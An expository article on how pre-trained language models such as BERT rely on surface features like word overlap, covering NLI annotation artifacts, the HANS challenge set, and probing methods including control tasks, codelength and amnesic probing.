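# Reliance on surface features in pre-trained language models and what it means for robustness

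## Pre-training, fine-tuning and the features a model can use

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that has learned the statistical patterns of a language from a large amount of general text. Developers often then train it further on examples of a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Models built this way score well on standard tests, and experiments show that they learn a good deal of grammar. Other experiments, most of them since 2018, show the same models basing their answers on much cruder properties of the text, such as whether it contains a certain word, how long it is, or how many words two sentences share. These cues tend to accompany the right answer in the training data but don't make it right, so a model that depends on them can go wrong when its inputs differ from that data. Its robustness, or how well it performs after such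 a change, therefore depends on which properties it uses.

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with two premises that contain exactly the same words. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". Most datasets for the task use three labels for the hypothesis, assuming the premise is true: entailment (it is true), contradiction (it is false) and neutral (it could be either).

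### How a language model becomes a classifier

Many of the experiments on surface features used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that is small by current standards. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe two exercises that make up pre-training, the first of the model's two training stages. In the main exercise, the training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, blanks out most of them, and trains the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. In the other, the network sees two stretches of text and predicts whether the second followed the first. Neither exercise needs human labels, so BERT could be trained on a large amount of text, 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia.

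Grammar helps a network fill in the blanks. In "The judges who met the actor [blank] late", "were" fits and "was" does not, because the verb must agree with "judges" even though "actor" is nearer. The training text doesn't label subjects, but a network that tracks them will fill more blanks correctly. For each token, the network computes a vector that depends on both the token and the surrounding text. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector is a list of 768 numbers. These vectors are the model's internal representation of its input.

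The second stage is fine-tuning. For inference, the developer joins premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a separator between them and a special classification token in front. The final vector of that first token, $C$, goes into one new layer with a weight matrix $W$, which has one row for each label:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top})$$

The softmax function turns the three resulting scores into probabilities. Training then adjusts the new matrix $W$ and all 110 million pre-trained weights to raise the probability of the correct label. $W$ has only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, so almost all of the classifier's initial weights come from pre-training. The larger version of BERT reached 86.7% accuracy on MultiNLI, a standard inference dataset, 4.6 points above the previous best.

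The fine-tuning loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If two features of the sentences lead to the same probabilities on the training examples, the loss is the same whichever feature the model uses.

### Target, surface and spurious features

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) defines a feature as a function that returns 1 if the input has a certain property and 0 if it doesn't. The target feature $t$ determines the label, meaning that some function $f$ satisfies $f(t(x)) = y$ for every possible input $x$ with label $y$, not just those in the training set. In natural language inference, the target feature is whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

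Lovering and colleagues define a spurious feature $s$ as any feature that is not a target feature. That covers a lot of harmless properties. The ones that cause trouble go with the label in the training data without determining it, and the term normally refers to these. (Other names for them are shortcuts, heuristics and biases.)

Features also differ in what a reader must know to detect them. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, call a feature a surface feature if one can read it off the string of characters and words, such as whether the sentence contains "the", whether "the" comes before "a", whether the sentence has more than a certain number of words, or whether it is in title case. Detecting a linguistic feature requires knowing something more abstract, such as parts of speech or sentence structure. One of their linguistic features is whether the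 main verb ends in "-ing", which is true of "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not of "Cats who are eating mice purr". Both sentences contain an "-ing" word, so one has to know which verb is the main one to tell them apart.

Spurious features are usually surface features, but not always. In some of the tasks that Lovering and colleagues built, the spurious feature was the tense of the main verb, which is a linguistic property. A surface feature can also be the target, as when the task is to find headlines in title case. Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is a surface feature that is also spurious for inference.

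### Four kinds of example

With one target feature and one spurious feature, every example falls into one of four cells. Here the spurious feature is that every word in the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and neutral and contradiction both count as "does not follow".

| | Hypothesis follows ($t = 1$) | Hypothesis does not follow ($t = 0$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **All its words are in the premise ($s = 1$)** | Both: "The judge was paid by the actor" / "The actor paid the judge" | Spurious only: "The actor was paid by the judge" / "The actor paid the judge" |
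| **It has new words ($s = 0$)** | Target only: "The judge was paid by the actor" / "Someone gave the judge money" | Neither: "The judge was paid by the actor" / "The judge bought a car" |

Suppose the training data fill only the "both" and "neither" cells. A rule that looks at nothing except $s$ and $t$ has to give an answer for each of the four cells, so there are $2^4 = 16$ such rules. The data fix the answer in two cells, which leaves four rules standing:

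- say "follows" when $t$ holds;
- say "follows" when $s$ holds;
- say "follows" only when both hold;
- say "follows" when at least one holds.

All four make no mistakes on the training data, and no number of additional examples from the same two cells would distinguish the four from one another.

Examples from the empty cells would eliminate some of these rules. A spurious-only example, labelled "does not follow", eliminates the second and fourth rules, but eliminating the third requires a target-only example. An example in which the two features disagree and the label matches the target is called a counterexample. Experimenters often vary the counterexample rate, which is the share of counterexamples in the training set. Lovering and colleagues vary it with spurious-only examples alone, arguing that real datasets always contain some cue that appears without the target.

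When the training data allow several rules, the one a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias. Warstadt and colleagues describe this bias as a learner's preferences among the functions that fit its training examples. Pre-training is one source of these preferences because it sets the weights from which fine-tuning starts.

### Why a held-out test set misses the problem

Researchers usually check a trained model by splitting their data at random, training on one part and testing on the held-out part. This test is called in-distribution because both parts come from the same distribution. It shows whether a model has merely memorised its training examples, but it can't show whether the model follows a spurious feature, because the random split gives the test set the same correlations as the training set. If the training data contain only "both" and "neither" examples, so does the test set,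 and all four rules above score 100%.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with a toy problem in vision. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images of the same kind. It could have done so using at least three features: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. When Geirhos and colleagues removed the link between position and category, performance fell to random guessing, so the network had been relying on position. They add that a convolutional network could not have done this, because its design makes it largely insensitive to an object's position, so it would have learned a different rule from the same images.

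The second test in that experiment was out-of-distribution, meaning that its examples came from a different distribution from the training data. A test can distinguish two rules only if it includes examples on which they give different answers, and a test set can differ from the training data in many ways without including any such examples.

### How the correlations get into the data

The large inference datasets show where spurious features come from and how persistent they are. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), written by about 2,500 online workers. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are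 running through a field", the instructions gave the example answers "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". This produced 570,152 pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten genres of written and spoken English, and crowd workers again wrote the hypotheses.

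It should be hard to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, because the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Two groups tested this by training classifiers that never saw the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier that looks at single words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network and ran the same test on nine other datasets. Their classifier did better than guessing the most common label on six of the ten. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had been asked to write the hypotheses.

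Gururangan and colleagues call the patterns behind these scores annotation artifacts, and suggest that they arise because workers adopt quick recipes. Workers write a true caption by making the original vaguer, so that a dog becomes an animal or a beach becomes "outdoors". They write a possible one by adding a purpose or an adjective. They write a false one by adding "not" or "nobody", or by saying that the people in the photo are sleeping, which rules out nearly anything else they might be doing. Several of these recipes already appear in the example from the instructions. Length also helps predict the label, since neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short.

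Word overlap is one of the artifacts. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Because the three classes are about equal in size, roughly 96% of the fully overlapping pairs are entailments. The individual pairs are correct, but Gururangan and colleagues note that the distribution of the sample is a problem. Some of the cues are also partly legitimate, since changing "dog" to "animal" often does produce an entailed sentence.

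Testing on unfamiliar text doesn't necessarily remove these surface features. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) explains that MultiNLI has a "matched" test set, from the genres in its training data, and a "mismatched" one, from other genres. The hypotheses in both were written in the same way, and the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

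Replacing the crowd workers with language models made the artifacts stronger. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023, and left the output unfiltered. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the generated datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by putting the people in water, and "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in its training set of some 134,000 pairs. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on the human-written SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's version, well above its score on SNLI, so testing on a second dataset will not always expose artifacts.

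A model trained on a dataset that contains a usable cue doesn't necessarily use that cue. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by splitting the test sets into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of the three inference models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap supports that conclusion, but the easy examples may also be easy for legitimate reasons, and a model that used only the artifacts could hardly have reached 72.7% on examples chosen because those artifacts mislead. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) make the same distinction between data and model in *UNMASK*. The odds of a contradiction in MultiNLI are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but they point out that this alone doesn't show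 whether BERT relies on the word.

### Information a model has and does not use

There is direct evidence that models use word overlap. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on sentence pairs with the subject and object exchanged, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". BERT got none of these pairs right.

Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, recover the kind of information needed to tell who called whom from BERT with more than 90% accuracy, according to earlier work that Lovering and colleagues cite. A lack of this information is therefore probably not the explanation. Fine-tuning might in principle have destroyed it, but McCoy and colleagues think this unlikely because MultiNLI is so much smaller than the text BERT had already learned from.

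Unlike the case with two empty cells, the MultiNLI training data contains evidence against the overlap rule. About 90% of the training examples with full word overlap are labeled "entailment", so the rule fails on about 10% of the examples it covers, while a rule based on meaning would fail on none. Lovering and colleagues ask, "Why would a model prefer a weak feature over a stronger one", if its representations contain both and the training data support both? They hypothesize that the answer depends on how easily the model can extract each feature after pre-training and on how many counterexamples the fine-tuning data contains.

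## What it means to say that a model encodes a feature

The evidence that BERT has information about who did what to whom comes from probes. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model encodes parts of speech. She takes sentences in which linguists have marked every word as a noun, a verb and so on, runs them through the model, and saves the vector $h$ that the model computes for each word. Then she trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the vectors. The simplest kind is linear:

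$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Training changes only the matrix $A$ and the offsets $b$. The model's own weights stay frozen, unlike in fine-tuning. Finally, she tests the probe on words from new sentences.

High accuracy shows that a function of the probe's form can predict the property from the vectors, but it should be judged against a baseline. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, for example, so a list of words with their usual tags would also score well without any information about the sentence. Researchers therefore train the same probe on vectors for isolated words, or on vectors from a network with random weights, and compare the accuracies.

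### What probes found in BERT

By this standard, BERT did well. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, probed it for eight kinds of linguistic annotation, including semantic roles, such as who pushed whom in "Mary pushed John". The probe received only the vectors of the words in question, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from them. On semantic roles, it scored 92.3 with the larger version of BERT and 76.5 with vectors for isolated words (scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100). On grammatical relations such as subject and object, it scored 95.4 and 80.2. The gain was smaller for finer points of meaning, such as whether the pusher was aware of pushing, where it scored 85.8 and 79.6.

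Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for entire syntactic trees. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The judges who met the actor arrived late", "judges" is one link from "arrived" and "actor" is three links away, although "actor" stands right next to the verb. Their probe is a single matrix $B$, trained so that squared distances between transformed vectors match distances in the tree:

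$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d_{\text{tree}}(i, j)$$

To recover a tree for a new sentence, they computed the distance between every pair of words and joined the words by the set of links with the smallest total distance. This got 79.8% of the links right for the smaller BERT and 82.5% for the larger one. Linking each word to its neighbour got 48.9%, and the same probe on an untrained network got 59.8%. A matrix that compressed the vectors to 64 or 128 dimensions did as well as a full-sized one, so the syntactic information takes up a fairly small part of the space.

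### A probe can learn the task itself

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it might learn the property from the labels rather than find it in the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the representation preserves all the information in the sentence, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. In that case, the probe's accuracy shows little about the model.

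Hewitt and Liang propose a check called a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they assign a random tag to every word in the vocabulary. If "dog" gets the adverb tag, every occurrence of "dog" counts as an adverb. These tags have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can predict them correctly only by memorising each word's tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

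They tested probes on ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on real part-of-speech tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags but 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. Cutting the first probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely affected its accuracy on real tags.

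Comparing representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one ranks higher. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word a vector stands for, which helps with both part-of-speech tagging and the control task.

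That explanation also reveals a weakness in the method. The random tags depend on word identity, which the vectors encode, so success on the control task isn't due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after testing a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

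A control task also rules out only the shortcut it imitates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The suspected shortcut was a vector's position in the chain of reasoning, so the control labels vary with position instead of with the word.

### Measuring ease of learning with codelength

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels. A sender and a receiver both have the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but only the sender has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Without using the vectors, the sender needs $\log_2 K$ bits for each label, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. If the sender and receiver share a classifier that gives the correct label probability $p$, that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit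 when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.15 bits when $p$ is 0.9, and about 3.3 bits when $p$ is 0.1.

The receiver doesn't start with a trained classifier, however, and sending one would cost bits too. The prequential code (also called the online code) gets around this by having both parties train the same classifier as they go:

1. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels at full price, $\log_2 K$ bits each.
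2. Both parties train a classifier on those labels, with the same settings and random seed, so they end up with identical weights $\theta_1$.
3. The sender uses this classifier to encode the next block of labels, up to number $t_2$.
4. Both parties train a new classifier on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the process until they reach $t_S = n$.

The total is the codelength:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{m=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{p(y_m \mid x_m; \theta_{j-1})}$$

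Here $\theta_{j-1}$ stands for the weights of the classifier trained on the first $t_{j-1}$ labels.

Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and each later step roughly doubled the amount sent.

An example with made-up numbers shows how codelength differs from accuracy. Suppose we have 800 sentences and two yes-or-no features: whether the sentence contains "the" and whether its main verb ends in "-ing". For either feature, a probe trained on all 800 sentences gets 99% of new sentences right. The blocks end at 100, 200, 400 and 800 sentences, and for simplicity the classifier gives the correct label the same probability throughout a block.

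| Labels sent | Contains "the": probability of correct label | Bits | Main verb in "-ing": probability of correct label | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | 0.50 (no classifier yet) | 100.0 | 0.50 (no classifier yet) | 100.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.90 | 15.2 | 0.50 | 100.0 |
| 201–400 | 0.97 | 8.8 | 0.70 | 102.9 |
| 401–800 | 0.99 | 5.8 | 0.90 | 60.8 |
| Total | | 129.8 | | 363.7 |

The two features have the same final accuracy, but the verb feature takes almost three times as many bits because the probe needs many more examples to learn it. Codelength depends on the whole learning curve, and the sum doesn't include the probe trained on all 800 sentences, which is the one an accuracy test would measure. Dividing the other feature's codelength by the verb feature's gives 0.36, and Lovering and colleagues use ratios of this kind to predict which feature a fine-tuned model will follow.

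Codelengths are comparable only when the datasets are the same size. If the example continued to 8,000 sentences, with a probability of 0.99 for both features on each added sentence, each total would grow by about 104 bits. The ratio would rise from 0.36 to 0.50, even though neither feature had become easier or harder.

On real data, codelength gave sensible results where accuracy didn't. Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's test on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. The probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took more bits to encode (about 302,000, compared with 173,000 for the real ones). Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight cases, while codelength was never shorter for them. Voita and Titov also tried a code that explicitly counts the bits needed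 to describe the probe's weights, and it gave similar totals.

### Codelength as a measure of inductive bias

Codelength is closely related to a learner's inductive bias. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, treat a representation and a probe as a single model and score the pair by its Bayesian evidence. This is the probability that the pair assigns to the full set of labels before any training, averaged over the weights $\theta$ that the probe might have:

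$$p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = \int p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}, \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

The chain rule of probability breaks the evidence into a series of predictions, each based on the labels that came before:

$$-\log_2 p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1}, x_{1:i})$$

The right-hand side is a prequential code in which every block contains one label, so for a Bayesian probe, high evidence and short codelength are the same thing. A pair scores well if it learns to predict the labels correctly from only a few of them, as one would expect of a learner whose biases suit the task.

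Immer and colleagues define a representation's inductive bias for a task as the highest evidence it achieves with any probe in a broad family. Across 28 tasks, random vectors never beat pre-trained ones by this measure, though they sometimes had in studies that relied on accuracy. BERT did not always score highest, and its multilingual version did worse at predicting verb tense than fastText, an older method that builds one fixed vector per word from fragments of its spelling. FastText also won on every word-level task in Turkish, which expresses much of its grammar through suffixes. On the word-level tasks, the best probe was usually nonlinear, so we can't assume that linear probes are the right way to measure how easily a feature can be extracted.

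This score describes how well a representation as a whole suits a task. Immer and colleagues note that it reflects every feature in the representation, with no assumption about which ones are spurious. A high score for natural language inference could therefore come partly from word overlap. Finding out which of two features is easier to learn requires measuring each one separately.

### Present, extractable and used

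When people say that a model encodes a feature, they may mean that the information is present, that it is easy to extract, or that the model uses it.

Saying that a representation contains information about a feature is a weak claim. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give the example of a mathematical problem with one correct answer. The question already determines the answer, so no information is missing in Shannon's sense, and the hard part is computing it. Similarly, a sentence already contains its syntactic tree in this sense, and so does any representation from which the sentence could be reconstructed.

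How easily a feature can be extracted depends on the learner and how much data it has. Processing can't add information about the input, but it can put that information into a form that a simple learner can use, and this is a large part of what pre-training contributes. Mao and colleagues found a related effect in two training checkpoints of the open model OLMo. Although both first solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, they diverged after the same further training with rewards for correct answers. The best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%.

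Saying that a model uses a feature means that its output would change if that information were removed. This is a causal claim, and neither a probe's accuracy nor its codelength can establish it, because both describe what a separate classifier does with the model's vectors. For example, when BERT makes errors on sentences with the subject and object swapped, information that probes can recover seems to have had little effect on its answers.

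### Testing use by removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test directly whether BERT uses a property to predict words. They train a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's vectors, then project the vectors to remove the directions the probe used. A new probe may still be able to predict the property from other directions, so they repeat these steps until a linear probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they feed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how much worse its predictions become.

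Deleting directions could lower BERT's accuracy whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. In their first experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any directions were removed.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (most common label) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
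| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's performance by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. Removing phrase boundaries did not lower it, although a probe could find them with over 80% accuracy. So the presence of phrase boundaries does not show that BERT uses them, at least in the final layer.

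The part-of-speech result also held when Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, as in pre-training. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Function words suffered most. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" dropped from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of".

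Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt BERT's predictions. With only six properties, this result can't exclude a moderate relationship. One of the six was the type of grammatical dependency, for which the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions. Removing 738 random directions lowered BERT's accuracy to 12%, so it is hard to tell how much the property itself contributes. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing, since the procedure removed few directions and the random control had almost no effect either.

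The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a property might survive in a more complicated form, and a null result doesn't prove that the property is unused. It can also remove other features that correlate with the property, which would make the property look more important than it is. Results also vary by layer. With the word hidden, removing phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers did reduce accuracy somewhat, so the model may use them early but not at the end. These experiments also concern only word prediction. Fine-tuning changes both the weights and the task, so a property that BERT doesn't use to predict words could still determine its answers as a classifier.

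### Probes can follow spurious features too

A probe is a classifier trained on a dataset, so it too can learn a spurious feature that a held-out test set from the same source won't reveal.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) shows this happening with probes for truth. Earlier research had found that a linear probe can separate true from false statements using a language model's internal vectors, and some researchers argued that the same direction works across many kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the order is always reversed. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly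 perfect on new statements of the same type.

They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Between layers 4 and 10 the score was close to 0, meaning that the probes rated nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that had learned nothing useful would have scored about 0.5, so these probes had learned some feature other than truth. One feature that would produce this pattern is whether the city is in the country, because a match makes the training statements true but the negated ones false.

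In the terms used for inference datasets, the training statements fill only the "both" and "neither" cells, and the negated statements are conflict cases. (Poulis and colleagues speak of surface features here. A match between city and country takes some geography to detect, so "spurious" fits better than "surface" under the definitions of Warstadt and colleagues.)

The problem went away deeper in the network. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that tracks truth whether or not a statement is negated. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12 their shares were equal, and in the middle layers the general direction accounted for more. In those layers, the probe trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones. The original test scores were near-perfect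 from layer 4 on, so a researcher could not have used them to tell which layers to trust.

Language proficiency is a messier example. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes on vectors from seven models to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. They used about 6,000 texts from nine collections in seven languages, and measured the probes' agreement with human ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The probes averaged 0.587 on test texts from the same collections as the training texts, but 0.379 when tested on a collection held out of training.

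A simple model that used only text length, average sentence length and average word length scored 0.446 on familiar collections and 0.336 on new ones. The probes' lead over this model shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of what they had seemed to detect beyond these crude surface features didn't carry over to the new collections.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan think that the probes had learned to recognise features of the collections, such as language and topic. This would help the probes predict a text's level, because knowing which collection a text came from narrows down its level considerably. In the Italian collection, 775 of the 806 texts are at A2 or B1, while one of the English collections has only one text below B1. Some of the drop may come from the collections' different rating methods, which could give the same label slightly different meanings. The three-feature model also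 did worse on unfamiliar collections, as one would expect if the labels differed in this way.

Measuring codelength does not prevent this kind of error. The early layers of Llama would probably give a short codelength for "truth" on the plain statements about cities, because a probe can learn some other feature that matches the labels there. The codelength would then measure how easily the probe learns that feature. Measuring the extractability of truth itself requires examples in which that feature does not match the truth labels.

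## What it means to say that a model relies on a surface feature

Poulis and colleagues could tell from the probes' answers on negated statements alone that the probes followed something other than truth. Researchers test whole classifiers in the same way. They build conflict cases, inputs for which the spurious feature and the target feature predict different labels, and check which label the model gives. A model relies on the spurious feature to the extent that its answers on these inputs follow that feature. This definition concerns only behaviour, so it applies to hand-written rules as well as neural networks.

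A model's predictions can correlate with a surface feature even if the model doesn't rely on it. About 90% of MultiNLI's training pairs with full word overlap are entailments, so a perfect classifier would also answer "entailment" for about 90% of them.

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, test whether a model relies on a word by comparing accuracies. They take the test examples that contain the word and split them by whether the label is the one that usually accompanies it in training. For example, 2,368 SNLI training pairs with "nobody" are contradictions and 13 are not. If the model doesn't rely on the word, its accuracy should be about the same in both groups. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a larger and refined version of BERT, on SNLI three times and pooled the roughly 50 words most strongly tied to each label. In every run, accuracy was higher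 on examples with the usual labels, and the odds of getting such a gap by chance were below one in $10^{22}$. The examples with unusual labels might also just be harder or more carelessly written, so it helps to have examples deliberately built so that the surface feature conflicts with the correct label.

### The HANS challenge set

McCoy and colleagues built such a set, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI follow one or more of three heuristics:

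| Heuristic: a premise entails... | A pair for which it fails | MultiNLI pairs for / against | BERT's accuracy on HANS when the hypothesis follows / doesn't follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any hypothesis made of its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 | 95% / 16% |
| any unbroken stretch of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 99% / 4% |
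| any complete phrase or clause in its syntactic tree (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 98% / 16% |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, and the MultiNLI counts overlap accordingly.

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in total. One template, "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]", produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" / "The actor ran". They chose a vocabulary in which any noun makes a plausible subject or object, so a model can't do well by rejecting absurd hypotheses such as "The book read the student". HANS has only two labels, and both "neutral" and "contradiction" count as "does not follow".

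BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set, but on HANS it labeled nearly every pair as entailment. It got between 4% and 16% of the non-entailed pairs right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. When Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way in 2026, it scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% (±9.8 points) on the non-entailed overlap pairs.

These averages cover constructions on which BERT's accuracy differed. BERT correctly rejected 39% of the non-entailed pairs with a conjunction, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" / "The actor saw the doctor". Part of this was a general tendency to reject pairs with conjunctions, because it also rejected 23% of those in which the second sentence does follow. It rejected 25% of the non-entailed pairs with a prepositional phrase, 18% of those with a relative clause, and none of those with the subject and object swapped.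 Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and similar sentences, it rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time but never rejected "The lawyer danced", which doesn't follow either. The bare overlap rule would never reject anything in HANS, so BERT was applying something close to that rule, with a few exceptions.

The sentences are fairly difficult for people too. Crowd workers got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain why almost all of BERT's errors were in one of these two cases.

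### Why BERT didn't use syntax

BERT makes errors when a sentence's subject and object are exchanged, but it probably has the syntactic information needed to avoid them. Results from probes suggest this, and McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same version of BERT was good at choosing verb forms that agree with the subject. According to the Missed Connection Hypothesis, described in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020), BERT makes these errors because too few fine-tuning examples show how the syntax it extracts bears on inference.

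MultiNLI gives a model very little reason to use syntax here. The 261 pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic make up about one in 1,500 training examples. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" / "I care". A model could handle those with a second surface rule that predicts a contradiction whenever a negation disappears. If no entailed pair fits that exception, the two rules together would get 2,291 overlapping pairs right and 128 wrong, which is 95% accuracy without any use of syntax.

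The training data can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the same data did not all fail to the same degree. McCoy and colleagues also tested three older models, one of which (SPINN) receives a syntactic tree as part of its input. SPINN got 11% of the non-entailed constituent pairs right, which is still very poor, while the other two got 1% and 3%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MultiNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, which a model with suitable biases can use. Whether the data gives "too little" signal therefore depends partly on the model.

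### Training on examples like those in HANS

If a shortage of counterexamples is the problem, adding some should help. McCoy and colleagues generated another 30,000 pairs from the HANS templates, added them to MultiNLI's 393,000, and retrained the models. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%.

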